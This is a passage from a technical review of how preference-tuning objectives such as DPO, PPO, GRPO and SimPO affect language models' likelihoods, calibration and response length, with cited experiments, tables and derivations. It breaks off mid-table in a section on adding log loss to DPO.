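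*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and Locatelli, 2024) likewise found that a higher likelihood for the better response does not necessarily improve performance and can reduce it. Higher likelihood was associated with better memorisation of factual patterns, while slightly lower likelihood tended to make outputs more diverse and help the model generalise.

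A fall in likelihood can still accompany serious harm, as it did in the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues. Filtering the training data in that experiment prevented the harm, but the likelihood fell anyway. The log-probabilities of the chosen responses therefore did not show whether harm had occurred, but sampling responses and checking their content would have.

The full-scale likelihood measurements described here come from training on fixed pairs. Developers can instead sample new pairs from the current model during training, which should weaken squeezing because the model still produces the rejected responses. The refusal experiment did not test this, because the models generated their responses before training began.

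## Confidence and accuracy before and after preference tuning

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 plotted the model's confidence against its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, before and after RLHF. The model was well calibrated before RLHF and less so after. This plot is an early source of the view that preference tuning makes models overconfident. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that later model reports stopped including this comparison.

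Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, got a different result when they measured calibration separately at each training stage of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They tested next-token prediction, recall of facts from Wikipedia, and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. SFT on instructions and example responses generally worsened calibration, and three subsequent epochs of PPO did not make it significantly worse.

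Both results can be true. The GPT-4 plot shows the model only before and after post-training, so it cannot separate the effect of RLHF from that of any SFT in between. Zhu and colleagues also ran PPO with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA had limited the damage in their SFT runs, so PPO on all the weights might have done more harm.

A simple scoring-rule explanation doesn't easily account for the damage from SFT, because SFT uses a strictly proper loss. Log loss did produce good calibration on the pretraining task. The ECE for next-token prediction was below 0.1 in every Pythia model that Zhu and colleagues tested, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. But their instruction datasets were small, and they trained the models on them for three passes. A model that memorises one response per prompt lowers its log loss by becoming certain of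 that response, much as DPO's gaps grow when each pair has a single label.

Consistent with this account, calibration mostly got worse with each pass, and machine-written examples harmed it more than human-written ones, which were more varied. On MMLU, one pass over the human-written examples improved calibration, but later passes undid the gain. A strictly proper loss gives calibrated answers only if what the model learns carries over to new questions.

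### Repairing calibration after DPO

In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) measured ECE in one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu, after each of pretraining, SFT and DPO. They conclude that pretrained models are typically well calibrated and that preference alignment makes them overconfident. They then tried to restore calibration in this model and three others, all chosen partly because they were poorly calibrated. The official Llama-3.1-8B was decently calibrated in their tests, so the four models' errors before recalibration are not typical of preference-tuned models.

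A model's confidence here is the probability it gives to one answer letter, divided by the total for all the answer letters. The repair, calibration-aware fine-tuning, trains the model with log loss on the correct letter for 3,000 questions. Xiao and colleagues compared it with temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant and so changes the confidence but not the chosen answer. The table shows the results on 2,000 other questions from the same three benchmarks.

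| Model | ECE after preference training | ECE with temperature scaling | ECE after fine-tuning | Accuracy before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 19.53% | 11.26% | 2.39% | 62.3%, 64.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.22% | 5.98% | 3.79% | 43.4%, 44.8% |
| Olmo 2-7B | 15.55% | 6.65% | 5.44% | 62.1%, 66.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.10% | 8.02% | 6.51% | 63.3%, 65.1% |

Fine-tuning had less of an advantage over temperature scaling on ARC-Challenge, a benchmark not used in the fine-tuning. It was clearly better for Olmo and Mistral, about equal for Llama, and worse for Vicuna (3.3% against 2.2%).

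Log loss on the correct letter is strictly proper for the event that this ECE measures, so theory predicts the improvement. The improvement doesn't show that the model was overconfident because it lacked such a loss, since adding one could help whatever the cause. The temperature results are more informative about the overconfidence itself, because a single constant removed between 42% and 60% of the error on the first set of questions. Much of the problem was therefore a general sharpening of the probabilities.

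The repair also did little harm to preference quality. When GPT-4 compared responses from the repaired and original models, the repaired ones won between 46% and 62% of the time, so whatever made the original models overconfident was not necessary for their responses to be preferred.

Xiao and colleagues blame preference collapse, which they think spreads from the training pairs to multiple-choice options. This explanation is plausible, but the repair experiment does not test it. A direct test would train the same SFT model with several values of $\beta$, or with several labels per pair, and compare the resulting ECEs.

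Xiao and colleagues also tried a more aggressive version, which applied log loss to the question text as well and added a penalty on ECE. Llama's accuracy on the first set of questions rose to 83%, but its ECE was 9.0%. On ARC-Challenge its accuracy was no better than with the simpler repair, so most of the gain was specific to the benchmarks used in training. They attribute the higher ECE to the model being too accurate to be perfectly calibrated. But no such limit exists for confidence in the top answer, because a model that gets 83% of questions right can reach an ECE of zero without changing any answers, by giving each one a confidence of 0.83.

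Training on the ECE penalty alone made the model drift towards random guessing, like Brier's unskilled forecaster, with almost no calibration error and 25% accuracy.

### SFT and DPO on the same labels

*Know When You're Wrong* allows a closer comparison because it trained one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on the same labels in three ways: SFT, DPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those with above-average reward. Here the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

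For multiple-choice and other classification tasks, the paper measured the probability of the chosen label relative to all the valid labels. For mathematics and trivia questions, it asked the model whether its own answer was correct and measured the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". This normalisation removes the effect of the valid labels' total probability, which DPO leaves undetermined.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
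|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly picked correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. It depends only on the ranking, so it can stay high when every confidence is inflated.

SFT was by far the best on both measures. DPO and GRPO both lowered ECE compared with the starting model, which had already been through reinforcement learning, although the paper concludes that they made confidence less reliable. Part of the drop in ECE comes from higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy when confidence is stuck near 1. DPO's lower AUROC is also weak evidence of harm, because nearly all of the decline came from one benchmark, the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K, where AUROC fell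 from 0.773 to 0.629. The average across the other six benchmarks hardly changed. The experiment shows that DPO failed to correct overconfidence that SFT corrected with the same labels.

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the least confident tenth of answers after SFT had an average confidence of 0.46 and an accuracy of 46%. After DPO, the least confident tenth had an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 45%. Each of the other nine tenths after DPO had an average confidence that rounds to 1.000, although accuracy ranged from 62% to 98%.

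Such extreme values limit how an application can use the confidence. In another test, on trivia questions, the system looked up documents only when confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that led to a lookup from 25% to only 31% with the starting model, but from 2% to 84% with the SFT model.

### From 60% to near-certainty

The paper always used the SFT label as the chosen response in its preference pairs. For classification and self-evaluation, the rejected response was a randomly sampled wrong label. For the mathematics and trivia answers themselves, it was an empty string, so those pairs taught the model to answer but not which answers were right.

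Preferences are therefore deterministic, because the correct label is always preferred. For a model that memorised the pairs, no finite gap would be optimal, which is the one-label problem again. Memorisation probably had little effect here, because DPO ran for 1,600 steps of 16 pairs. That is 25,600 pairs, less than one pass through the 35,000 training examples.

DPO's optimum can be overconfident even without memorisation. Suppose there is a group of questions that the model cannot tell apart, and option $i$ is correct for a fraction $q_i$ of them. Since the rejected option is a random wrong one, the preference probability for $i$ over $j$ is

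$$\frac{q_i}{q_i+q_j}.$$

This is exactly the Bradley–Terry model with strengths $q_i$. DPO's best policy, considering only the valid options, is therefore

$$\pi(i)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(i)\,q_i^{1/\beta},$$

whereas SFT's best policy is $\pi(i)=q_i$.

GRPO has a different optimum. The expected reward for an answer sampled from the policy is $\sum_i\pi(i)\,q_i$, the average probability given to the correct option. This is one minus the linear loss from the rain example, so without a penalty the best policy puts all its probability on the option most likely to be correct. With a KL penalty of strength $\kappa$, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(i)\,e^{q_i/\kappa}$.

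The table applies these formulas to a yes-or-no question for which "yes" is right 60% of the time. The experiment used $\beta=0.05$ and $\kappa=0.001$.

| Objective | Reference probability of "yes" | Best probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | not used | 0.60 |
| DPO, $\beta=1$ | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| DPO, $\beta=1$ | 0.6 | 0.69 |
| DPO, $\beta=0.05$ | 0.5 | 0.9997 |
| Reward for correctness, $\kappa=0.001$ | 0.5 | 1.00 |

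The second row shows that a pairwise loss does not always harm calibration. In the third row, the reference is already calibrated, and DPO counts the same evidence a second time. At $\beta=0.05$, DPO raises the odds of 1.5 to the twentieth power. The pairwise forecast is correct in all three DPO rows, and only the policy's own probabilities are overconfident.

The formula may also explain why temperature scaling helps. Dividing the logits of DPO's best policy by $1/\beta$ gives $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(i)^{\beta}\,q_i$, which is close to $q_i$ when $\beta$ is small and the reference is not too extreme. Xiao and colleagues used models trained on general preferences, so the match with their results is only suggestive.

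A sharper test of this explanation is to raise each ratio $\pi(i)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(i)$ to the power $\beta$ and normalise. If the explanation is right, this should give calibrated answer probabilities from the same overconfident policy. *Know When You're Wrong* reports calibration only for the policy's own probabilities. Its starting model was also close to certain on most questions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a small $\beta$ from overconfidence inherited from the reference. Running DPO from the calibrated SFT model at several values of $\beta$ would separate the two.

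### Confidence stated in words

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied the confidence that models state rather than the probabilities they assign to their answers. The models answered CommonsenseQA questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Models trained with PPO or DPO gave mostly high ratings, while the SFT models they were trained from used more of the scale.

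To find out why, Leng and colleagues took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and appended random confidence scores. In one test they compared two copies of the same response, one with a confidence score of 7 to 10 and the other with 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, even when the response was the rejected one in the original pair. A DPO-trained model showed the same bias when its log-ratios served as rewards.

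This cause is compatible with a proper loss. If annotators tend to pick confident responses, an accurate forecast of their choices also favours confidence, and training passes that preference on to the policy. But Leng and colleagues tested reward models rather than annotators, and note that preference datasets rarely contain explicit confidence scores. The bias could therefore come from how reward models extrapolate to unusual text.

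Stated confidence can rise without worsening calibration if accuracy rises too. Leng and colleagues' measurements of PPO are mixed, although they write that it degraded calibration. They tested models on six datasets, each with direct answers and with step-by-step reasoning. For Llama3-8B, PPO lowered the ECE of stated confidence in nine of the twelve tests. For Mistral-7B with direct answers, it raised ECE on five of the six datasets, by less than 0.02 each time. DPO raised Mistral's ECE in six of the twelve tests and lowered it in the other six.

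Their remedy adds pairs that differ only in stated confidence. A chosen response should score higher when it states high confidence, and a rejected response should score higher when it states low confidence. With direct answers, this cut the ECE of the DPO version of Mistral-7B from 0.177 to 0.051 on CommonsenseQA and from 0.291 to 0.104 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Standard DPO on the same extra dataset reached 0.116 and 0.212, so the additional training accounts for nearly half of the improvement.

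A second method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward during PPO. If $\hat r$ is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, $\bar r$ a running average of such rewards, and $s$ the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the adjusted reward is

$$\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5).$$

This is linear in $s$, so a model's best report is complete confidence when the expected score of its answer is above average, and zero confidence otherwise. A report of 0.7 is never the best one, so the method is improper as a way of eliciting honest confidence. It still lowered ECE relative to standard PPO on all six datasets when Llama3-8B answered directly, for example from 0.173 to 0.046 on CommonsenseQA. Any pressure against high confidence in bad answers can help a model that is nearly always confident, even if the incentive doesn't reward honest reports.

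### Overconfidence without preference pairs

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers uses no annotators, preference pairs or learned reward model. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics problems. The model's average confidence on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong school students, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

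ECE can fall simply because accuracy improves, so the paper also reports a version that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This version rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Overconfidence can therefore occur without pairwise losses or biased reward models, though either could add to it.

The result leaves open a broader scoring-rule explanation. A reward of 1 for a correct answer amounts to the linear score, which favours certainty. DPO has a similar effect with a proper loss and a small $\beta$. Log loss on labelled answers directly scores the policy's probability as a forecast that the answer is correct, but neither of these objectives does. Other researchers have added a Brier score to the reward, which improved calibration on the same exam but lowered accuracy.

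Ma and colleagues argue instead that without a term that encourages variety, every optimal policy puts all its probability on a single correct response. This is too strong, because if two responses are both correct, any split of probability between them earns the full reward. But the reward does favour certainty on questions where the model cannot distinguish the right answer from wrong ones, and this is enough to produce overconfidence.

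GRPO does not always increase calibration error. In *Know When You're Wrong* it lowered average ECE slightly, from 0.163 to 0.135, as accuracy rose. The model was already so confident that further training could raise its confidence only a little.

### Chat format and the incentive to guess

Some overconfidence may come from the chat format. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a 2026 finding that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer supplied by the user. Comparing a base model without chat formatting to a tuned model with it could therefore mix the effects of training and the prompt. The chat format cannot explain the large difference between SFT and DPO in the shared-label experiment, since both runs started from the same chat model and trained on chat-formatted data.

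Benchmarks may also encourage models to guess. According to Kalai and others (2025), as cited by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, most benchmarks give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, and abstaining earns nothing. If benchmarks deducted $c$ points for a wrong answer, guessing would score higher on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeded $c/(1+c)$, which is 50% for $c=1$ and 75% for $c=3$.

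This incentive explains why a model answers when it could abstain, but not why its probabilities are wrong. A model can correctly give its best guess a probability of 0.1 and still output that guess. The multiple-choice tests above have no option to abstain, so overconfidence on them must have another cause.

Recent models differ widely in how often they guess. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it fails to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November 2026 rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗* (2026) reports that Google's rate rose in late October from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 11% for the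 newer Gemini 4 Carbon.

These rates are weak evidence about calibration, because the test compares answers with refusals rather than confidence with accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model would have a rate of 100% if it always gave its best guess. A high rate also does not mean poor knowledge, since GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in factual accuracy on the same test.

The differences cannot be attributed to preference tuning either, because Artificial Analysis tests finished models, which also differ in their pretraining data, their reinforcement learning, how developers trained them to decline questions, and how much they reason before answering. Even the change between the two Gemini models could come from any of these. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the developers' own reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash,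 and found no calibration results in any. Isolating the effect of preference tuning would require testing checkpoints of one model from immediately before and after that stage, with the same prompts and the same option to abstain.

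## Response length before and after preference tuning

Language models often write longer responses after preference tuning. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on two datasets in which chosen responses are only slightly longer than rejected ones. Chosen responses average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic-HH, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in a dataset of Reddit summaries. After training, the models' responses were about twice as long as those in the data.

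Longer responses after preference tuning have at least three possible causes. Annotators, or the reward models and judges used in their place, may favour longer responses, and training with a proper loss will reproduce that preference. The loss may also add its own bias because it sums log-probabilities over tokens, so a long response can change the score gap more. Finally, likelihood displacement may shift probability from both responses in a pair to longer unseen responses.

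If only one cause were at work, three experiments could identify it:

| Change to training | If annotators prefer length | If summing over tokens is the cause | If displaced probability lands on long responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance the pairs for length | growth stops | growth continues | growth continues |
| Divide each score by length | growth continues | growth stops | growth may continue |
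| Keep chosen responses likely with an extra term | growth continues | growth continues | growth stops |

### How a four-token difference can double response length

Outputs can become longer than the responses in the training data even if the model has learned the annotators' preference correctly. Suppose reward depends only on length and rises by a small amount $r$ per token. Suppose also that lengths under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with variance $s^2$, and that each pair contains two independent samples from that policy.

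Annotators then pick a response that is $\Delta$ tokens longer with probability of about $\tfrac12+\tfrac{r\Delta}{4}$. This makes chosen responses longer than rejected ones by an average of $D\approx rs^2$. DPO's best policy multiplies the reference probability of an $n$-token response by a factor proportional to $e^{rn/\beta}$, which raises the average length by $rs^2/\beta$. So

$$\text{increase in average length}\approx\frac{D}{\beta}.$$

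For Anthropic-HH, $D$ is 3.9 tokens. Park and colleagues used $\beta=0.5$, 0.1 and 0.05, for which the formula gives increases of about 8, 39 and 78 tokens. Responses in the data average just under 80 tokens, so the largest increase would double their length. Park and colleagues found longer outputs at smaller $\beta$, as the formula predicts. Real lengths are skewed, so the formula is only a rough guide, but a doubling is not by itself evidence of a faulty loss or of displaced probability.

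### Reward models and judges that favour length

Under PPO, a reward model gives each sampled response a single number, so a pairwise loss that sums over tokens cannot be the cause of longer outputs. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA-7B with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT contains long answers that people compared, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains dialogues with machine-generated preferences.

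| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain at similar length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Average tokens after PPO with balanced pairs | not reported | 148 | 82 |

Singhal and colleagues compared the rewards of outputs from before and after PPO within 20-token length bands, to measure how much of the reward gain remained at similar length. On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from longer outputs.

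They then balanced the reward model's training data by discarding pairs until, for any given difference in length, the longer response won as often as the shorter one. On Stack, outputs became shorter than before PPO, and an AI judge preferred them to standard PPO's outputs in 57% of comparisons. This is good evidence that the reward model had learned to favour length from the original pairs. On RLCD, outputs still grew by 39%, and the correlation between reward and length barely fell, from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model's accuracy was only 52.6%, close to chance.

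Balancing the preference data by length may fail because reward models learn most from a few easy pairs. Singhal and colleagues found that the longer response was preferred in most of the pairs a reward model predicted most confidently. When the model was confidently wrong, it had usually favoured the longer response.

In another experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a reward for approaching a target length. These models beat the SFT model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets, against 58%, 58% and 63% for standard PPO. The judge's bias towards longer outputs doesn't fully explain these results. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight SFT outputs gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%, whereas the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. They suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the model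 has to become more descriptive to reach the target.

Judges that favour length also complicate evaluation. AlpacaEval 2 therefore reports a length-controlled win rate alongside the raw one. It fits a statistical model to the judge's choices and predicts the win rate with the difference in length set to zero.

Controlling for length can reverse the ranking of two methods. In *SimPO*'s comparison on Mistral-7B-Instruct, CPO, a reference-free loss with an SFT term, had a higher raw win rate than DPO (28.8% against 24.9%) but a lower length-controlled one (23.8% against 26.8%). SimPO training made Gemma-2-9B's outputs 17% longer and raised its raw win rate by 27.8 points and its length-controlled win rate by 21.3 points.

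Length-controlled win rates still depend on the judge. The released Llama-3-8B-Instruct model scored 26.0% in the *SimPO* paper and 38.3% in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024), which used a different version of GPT-4 as the judge. The adjustment also cannot distinguish padding from useful detail, so it may lower the score of a model whose answers are longer for good reason.

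### Summed scores with and without a reference policy

Liu and colleagues argue that DPO itself is sensitive to length. They differentiate its loss with respect to the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and find that the ratio of the two derivatives is $\pi(y_l\mid x)/\pi(y_w\mid x)$. The longer response usually has a much lower probability, and so a larger derivative. They conclude that DPO pushes the model hardest towards chosen responses that are long.

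However, training changes the probabilities only through the model's parameters. The derivative of a probability with respect to a parameter is the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so the tiny probability cancels. The DPO loss therefore has gradients of equal size and opposite sign with respect to the two responses' log-probabilities, regardless of the responses' lengths.

Length can still matter because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. Raising every token's log-probability by 0.01 adds 1 nat to a 100-token response and 2 nats to a 200-token one. The same per-token change therefore widens the gap more for a longer response, whether it raises the chosen response or lowers the rejected one. Suppose training can only multiply each response's reference probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\theta n}$, where $n$ is the response's length in tokens.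 If chosen responses are longer as often as they are shorter, and by the same amounts, DPO's expected loss is lowest at $\theta=0$, so summing over tokens does not create a length bias in this simple case.

Without a reference policy, preference tuning can push a model towards longer responses even when annotators choose longer and shorter responses equally often. Suppose each token has a probability of 0.9 and the score is $2\log\pi(y\mid x)$. A 20-token response then starts 2.1 points behind a 10-token one. The logistic loss gives the pair a weight of 0.89 if annotators chose the longer response, but only 0.11 if they chose the shorter one. DPO avoids this because both scores are zero when training starts from the reference, so each pair gets a weight of 0.5.

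The *SimPO* ablations are consistent with this analysis. Removing length normalisation led to long, repetitive text, and the length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9% for an SFT Mistral-7B model and from 32.1% to 19.1% for the Instruct version. Models trained without normalisation also learned poorly from pairs whose chosen response was shorter, and often still scored the rejected response higher after training.

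*SimPO* also measured the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability per token on held-out data. The correlation was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. These correlations are a poor guide to output length, because DPO's outputs were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter.

### Dividing the score by length

If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of 0.35 and a 20-token response 0.12, so the policy generates the shorter one about 2.9 times as often. Both responses have an average log-probability of −0.105. A length-normalised loss such as SimPO bases its forecast on these averages rather than on the policy's sequence probabilities, so it gives the two responses equal scores and forecasts that annotators will split evenly between them.

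The loss is still strictly proper for the annotator's choice, because the link between the gap and the preference probability is unchanged. But the policy needed to produce a given gap now depends on response length. SimPO's gap for two responses of $n$ tokens each is $\beta/n$ times the difference between their log-probabilities. With $\beta=2$ and no target margin, a forecast of 0.7 requires the policy to make one 20-token response about 4,800 times as likely as another. DPO requires the same ratio at $\beta=0.1$ if the reference model gives both responses equal probability. For 200-token responses, SimPO's ratio must exceed $10^{36}$.

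Zhou and colleagues derive the division by length from the theory of proper losses. They look for a single probability $q$ that best represents a response's token probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$. "Best" means having the smallest total Bregman divergence from them, where Bregman divergences are the excess losses that proper losses produce. For a divergence built from a convex function $\phi$, the solution is a generalised mean:

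$$\phi'(q)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\phi'(p_k).$$

For the KL divergence, $\phi'(p)=\log p+1$, so $q$ is the geometric mean and

$$\log q=\frac1n\log\pi(y\mid x).$$

This is SimPO's score before scaling by $\beta$. The derivation justifies $q$ as a summary of token probabilities, but not as a probability of the response. In the example, both responses have $q=0.9$, and two different responses to the same prompt cannot both have a probability of 0.9.

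### Adding a length term to the gap

Park and colleagues keep the summed score and the reference policy, but subtract $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the RLHF objective. The same steps that lead to DPO then give the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(g+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big),$$

where $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens. They call the method R-DPO.

The new term lets part of the forecast come from length alone. If A is 50 tokens longer than B and $\alpha=0.01$, the term adds 0.5 in A's favour. A forecast of 0.7 for A then requires a policy gap $d$ of only 0.35 instead of 0.85. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference model that gives A and B equal probability, this reduces the policy's odds of A over B from about 4,800 to 1 to about 32 to 1. The loss stays strictly proper for the annotator's choice, with link $\sigma\big(d+\alpha(|A|-|B|)\big)$. Unlike SimPO's target margin, the added term favours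 the longer response even when the annotator rejects it. R-DPO can therefore predict a preference for longer responses without training the policy to favour them as strongly.

A model that memorises one label per pair still has no finite best gap, so the length term only changes how much each pair counts during training. In the example, a pair starts with a weight of 0.38 if annotators chose the longer response and 0.62 if they chose the shorter one.

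Zhou and colleagues obtain a similar correction from the Itakura–Saito divergence, for which $\phi(p)=-\log p$. The best single probability is now the harmonic mean, which they write as

$$\log q=\log\pi(y\mid x)+\alpha_y n.$$

The harmonic mean is much more sensitive than the geometric mean to a single unlikely token. If nine tokens each have probability 0.9 and one has probability 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.57 and the harmonic mean is 0.09.

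This result explains the form of Park and colleagues' correction better than its size. They use the same $\alpha$ for every response, whereas $\alpha_y$ depends on the response's length and token probabilities, and changes during training. If every token has probability 0.9, $\alpha_y$ is 0.095 for a 10-token response and 0.100 for a 20-token one. Zhou and colleagues suggest replacing $n$ with $n-1$, which makes it 0.105 in both cases. If the harmonic mean also replaced the reference probabilities, the corrections would cancel at the start of training, whereas the term in R-DPO does not.

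In Park and colleagues' experiments, R-DPO kept average lengths much closer to those of the SFT model than DPO did. At the same $\beta$, its win rates against the dataset's chosen responses did not differ significantly from DPO's, even though the judge, GPT-4, tends to favour longer responses. With weaker KL penalties, R-DPO matched the length of DPO at $\beta=0.5$, and its win rates were about 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries.

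During two epochs of training on Anthropic-HH at $\beta=0.1$, standard DPO almost doubled response length within the first tenth of an epoch and reached its best win rate at that point. R-DPO kept improving and finished with a higher win rate and responses almost half as long.

### Output lengths under different losses

Liu and colleagues trained six models on UltraFeedback with several losses. Their own method, LD-DPO, gives less weight to the tokens in the longer response that exceed the length of the shorter one. The table shows average tokens per response on AlpacaEval 2.

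| Starting model | Before | DPO | SimPO | R-DPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B after SFT | 220 | 266 | 246 | 198 | 208 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 452 | 487 | 471 | 461 | 449 |
| Llama3-8B after SFT | 167 | 235 | 194 | 155 | 144 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 326 | 393 | 374 | 318 | 308 |
| Qwen2-7B after SFT | 173 | 204 | 181 | 168 | 155 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 373 | 437 | 430 | 365 | 356 |

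DPO made responses 8% to 41% longer here, except that Qwen2-7B-Instruct's responses on MT-Bench became 11% shorter. SimPO's increases were 11% to 74% smaller than DPO's. If summing over tokens were the only cause, dividing by length, as SimPO does, should have removed the whole increase. However, SimPO also drops the reference policy and adds a target margin, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

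LD-DPO also had the highest length-controlled win rate for every model. With Llama3-8B-Instruct, for example, it scored 44.0% and DPO scored 40.2%. But Liu and colleagues tried ten values of LD-DPO's weight and only one setting for each of the other methods. LD-DPO's shorter outputs do not show that summation causes verbosity, because reducing the weight of the extra tokens also reduces the influence of whatever annotators liked about them.

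Comparing two papers gives better evidence that summing the loss over tokens is not enough to make responses longer. DPO on UltraFeedback's pairs made Llama3-8B-Instruct's responses 21% longer. The *SimPO* paper also applied DPO to this model, but used pairs of the model's own responses to UltraFeedback's prompts. A reward model, PairRM, picked the best and worst of five responses to form each pair. Responses became 3% shorter on the same benchmark, although the loss was again summed over tokens. The training settings may also have differed. The difference in length is consistent with both a preference for longer responses in the original pairs and displacement, which should be weaker when the model generates its own rejected responses.

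### Evidence that displaced probability lands on long responses

Park and colleagues give the best-known evidence that the problem arises on unseen responses. They used DPO's scaled log-ratios as rewards and checked how well length predicted them. On the training pairs, reward had little or no correlation with length. On responses sampled from the trained policy, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in reward. They conclude that DPO exploits length outside its training distribution.

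However, some correlation with length is unavoidable on a policy's own samples. When the policy generates a token, the expected log-ratio to the reference is a KL divergence, which is never negative. If it averages 0.05 nats, a 100-token sample has a total log-ratio of about 5 and a 200-token sample about 10, even if training had nothing to do with length. Running the same regression on a policy trained on preferences unrelated to length would show how much of the 30% to 46% comes from this effect.

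The weak correlation on training pairs doesn't rule out a learned preference for length either. With a difference of 3.9 tokens and Anthropic-HH's standard deviation of about 74 tokens, the earlier formula gives a reward of only 0.0007 per token. A response one standard deviation longer then gets only about 0.05 more reward, which is easy to miss among differences in quality.

Rafailov and colleagues repeated the regression on held-out prompts in their summarisation runs. Length explained more of the variance for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and more when the policy stayed close to the reference. They suggest that models with limited capacity rely on simple features such as length. If displaced probability went mainly to long responses, length should arguably explain more of the variance as policies move further from the reference, but they found the opposite. Their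 toy problem, in which probability did move to unseen sequences, cannot test this because every sequence had the same length.

An ablation by Liu and colleagues is more suggestive. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, they reduced the weight of the extra tokens only when the rejected response was the longer one. Such pairs should train a model to be brief, so if annotators' preferences are the main cause of the increase in length, weakening these pairs should make outputs longer. Instead, the average fell from 393 tokens to 351, almost exactly as much as when they changed only the pairs with longer chosen responses.

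One possible explanation is that lowering the probability of the end of a long rejected response also makes the model less likely to stop there, which moves probability to even longer text. Liu and colleagues instead suggest that their change redirects training towards the shorter chosen response. They did not measure where the probability went, and this is one result from one model.

CPO has an SFT term that helps keep the chosen responses likely, yet its outputs were on average 50% longer than SimPO's. Displacement is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of long outputs, but CPO also sums log-probabilities over tokens without a reference policy, which can lengthen outputs by itself.

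The displaced-probability account has little direct evidence, because none of these experiments tracked both falling likelihoods and output length while controlling for length differences within the pairs. A direct test would use pairs of equally long responses to train one model with DPO alone and another with DPO plus a term that keeps the chosen responses likely, sampling from both throughout training. If outputs grew longer only in the model trained without the extra term, displacement would be the most likely cause.

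## Experiments that change the objective

If displacement happens because preference losses do not constrain the total probability of the labelled responses, adding a term that scores absolute probabilities should stop it while keeping the pairwise forecasts as accurate as before. Changing only how much each pair counts should not stop displacement. Researchers have built losses of both kinds, mostly to improve the text that models write, but their results also test this explanation.

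### Adding log loss on the chosen response

RPO, the simplest of these methods, adds the SFT loss on the chosen response, $-\lambda\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$, to DPO's loss. In the four-response example, the chosen response is A 70% of the time and B 30%. The added term includes the penalty $-\log m$ on the total probability $m$ of A and B, so for any positive $\lambda$ the loss is lowest when $m=1$. This stops displacement but overcorrects, leaving C and D with no probability.

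The effect on the pairwise forecast depends on $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | $\lambda$ | Best probability of A | Forecast that A beats B |
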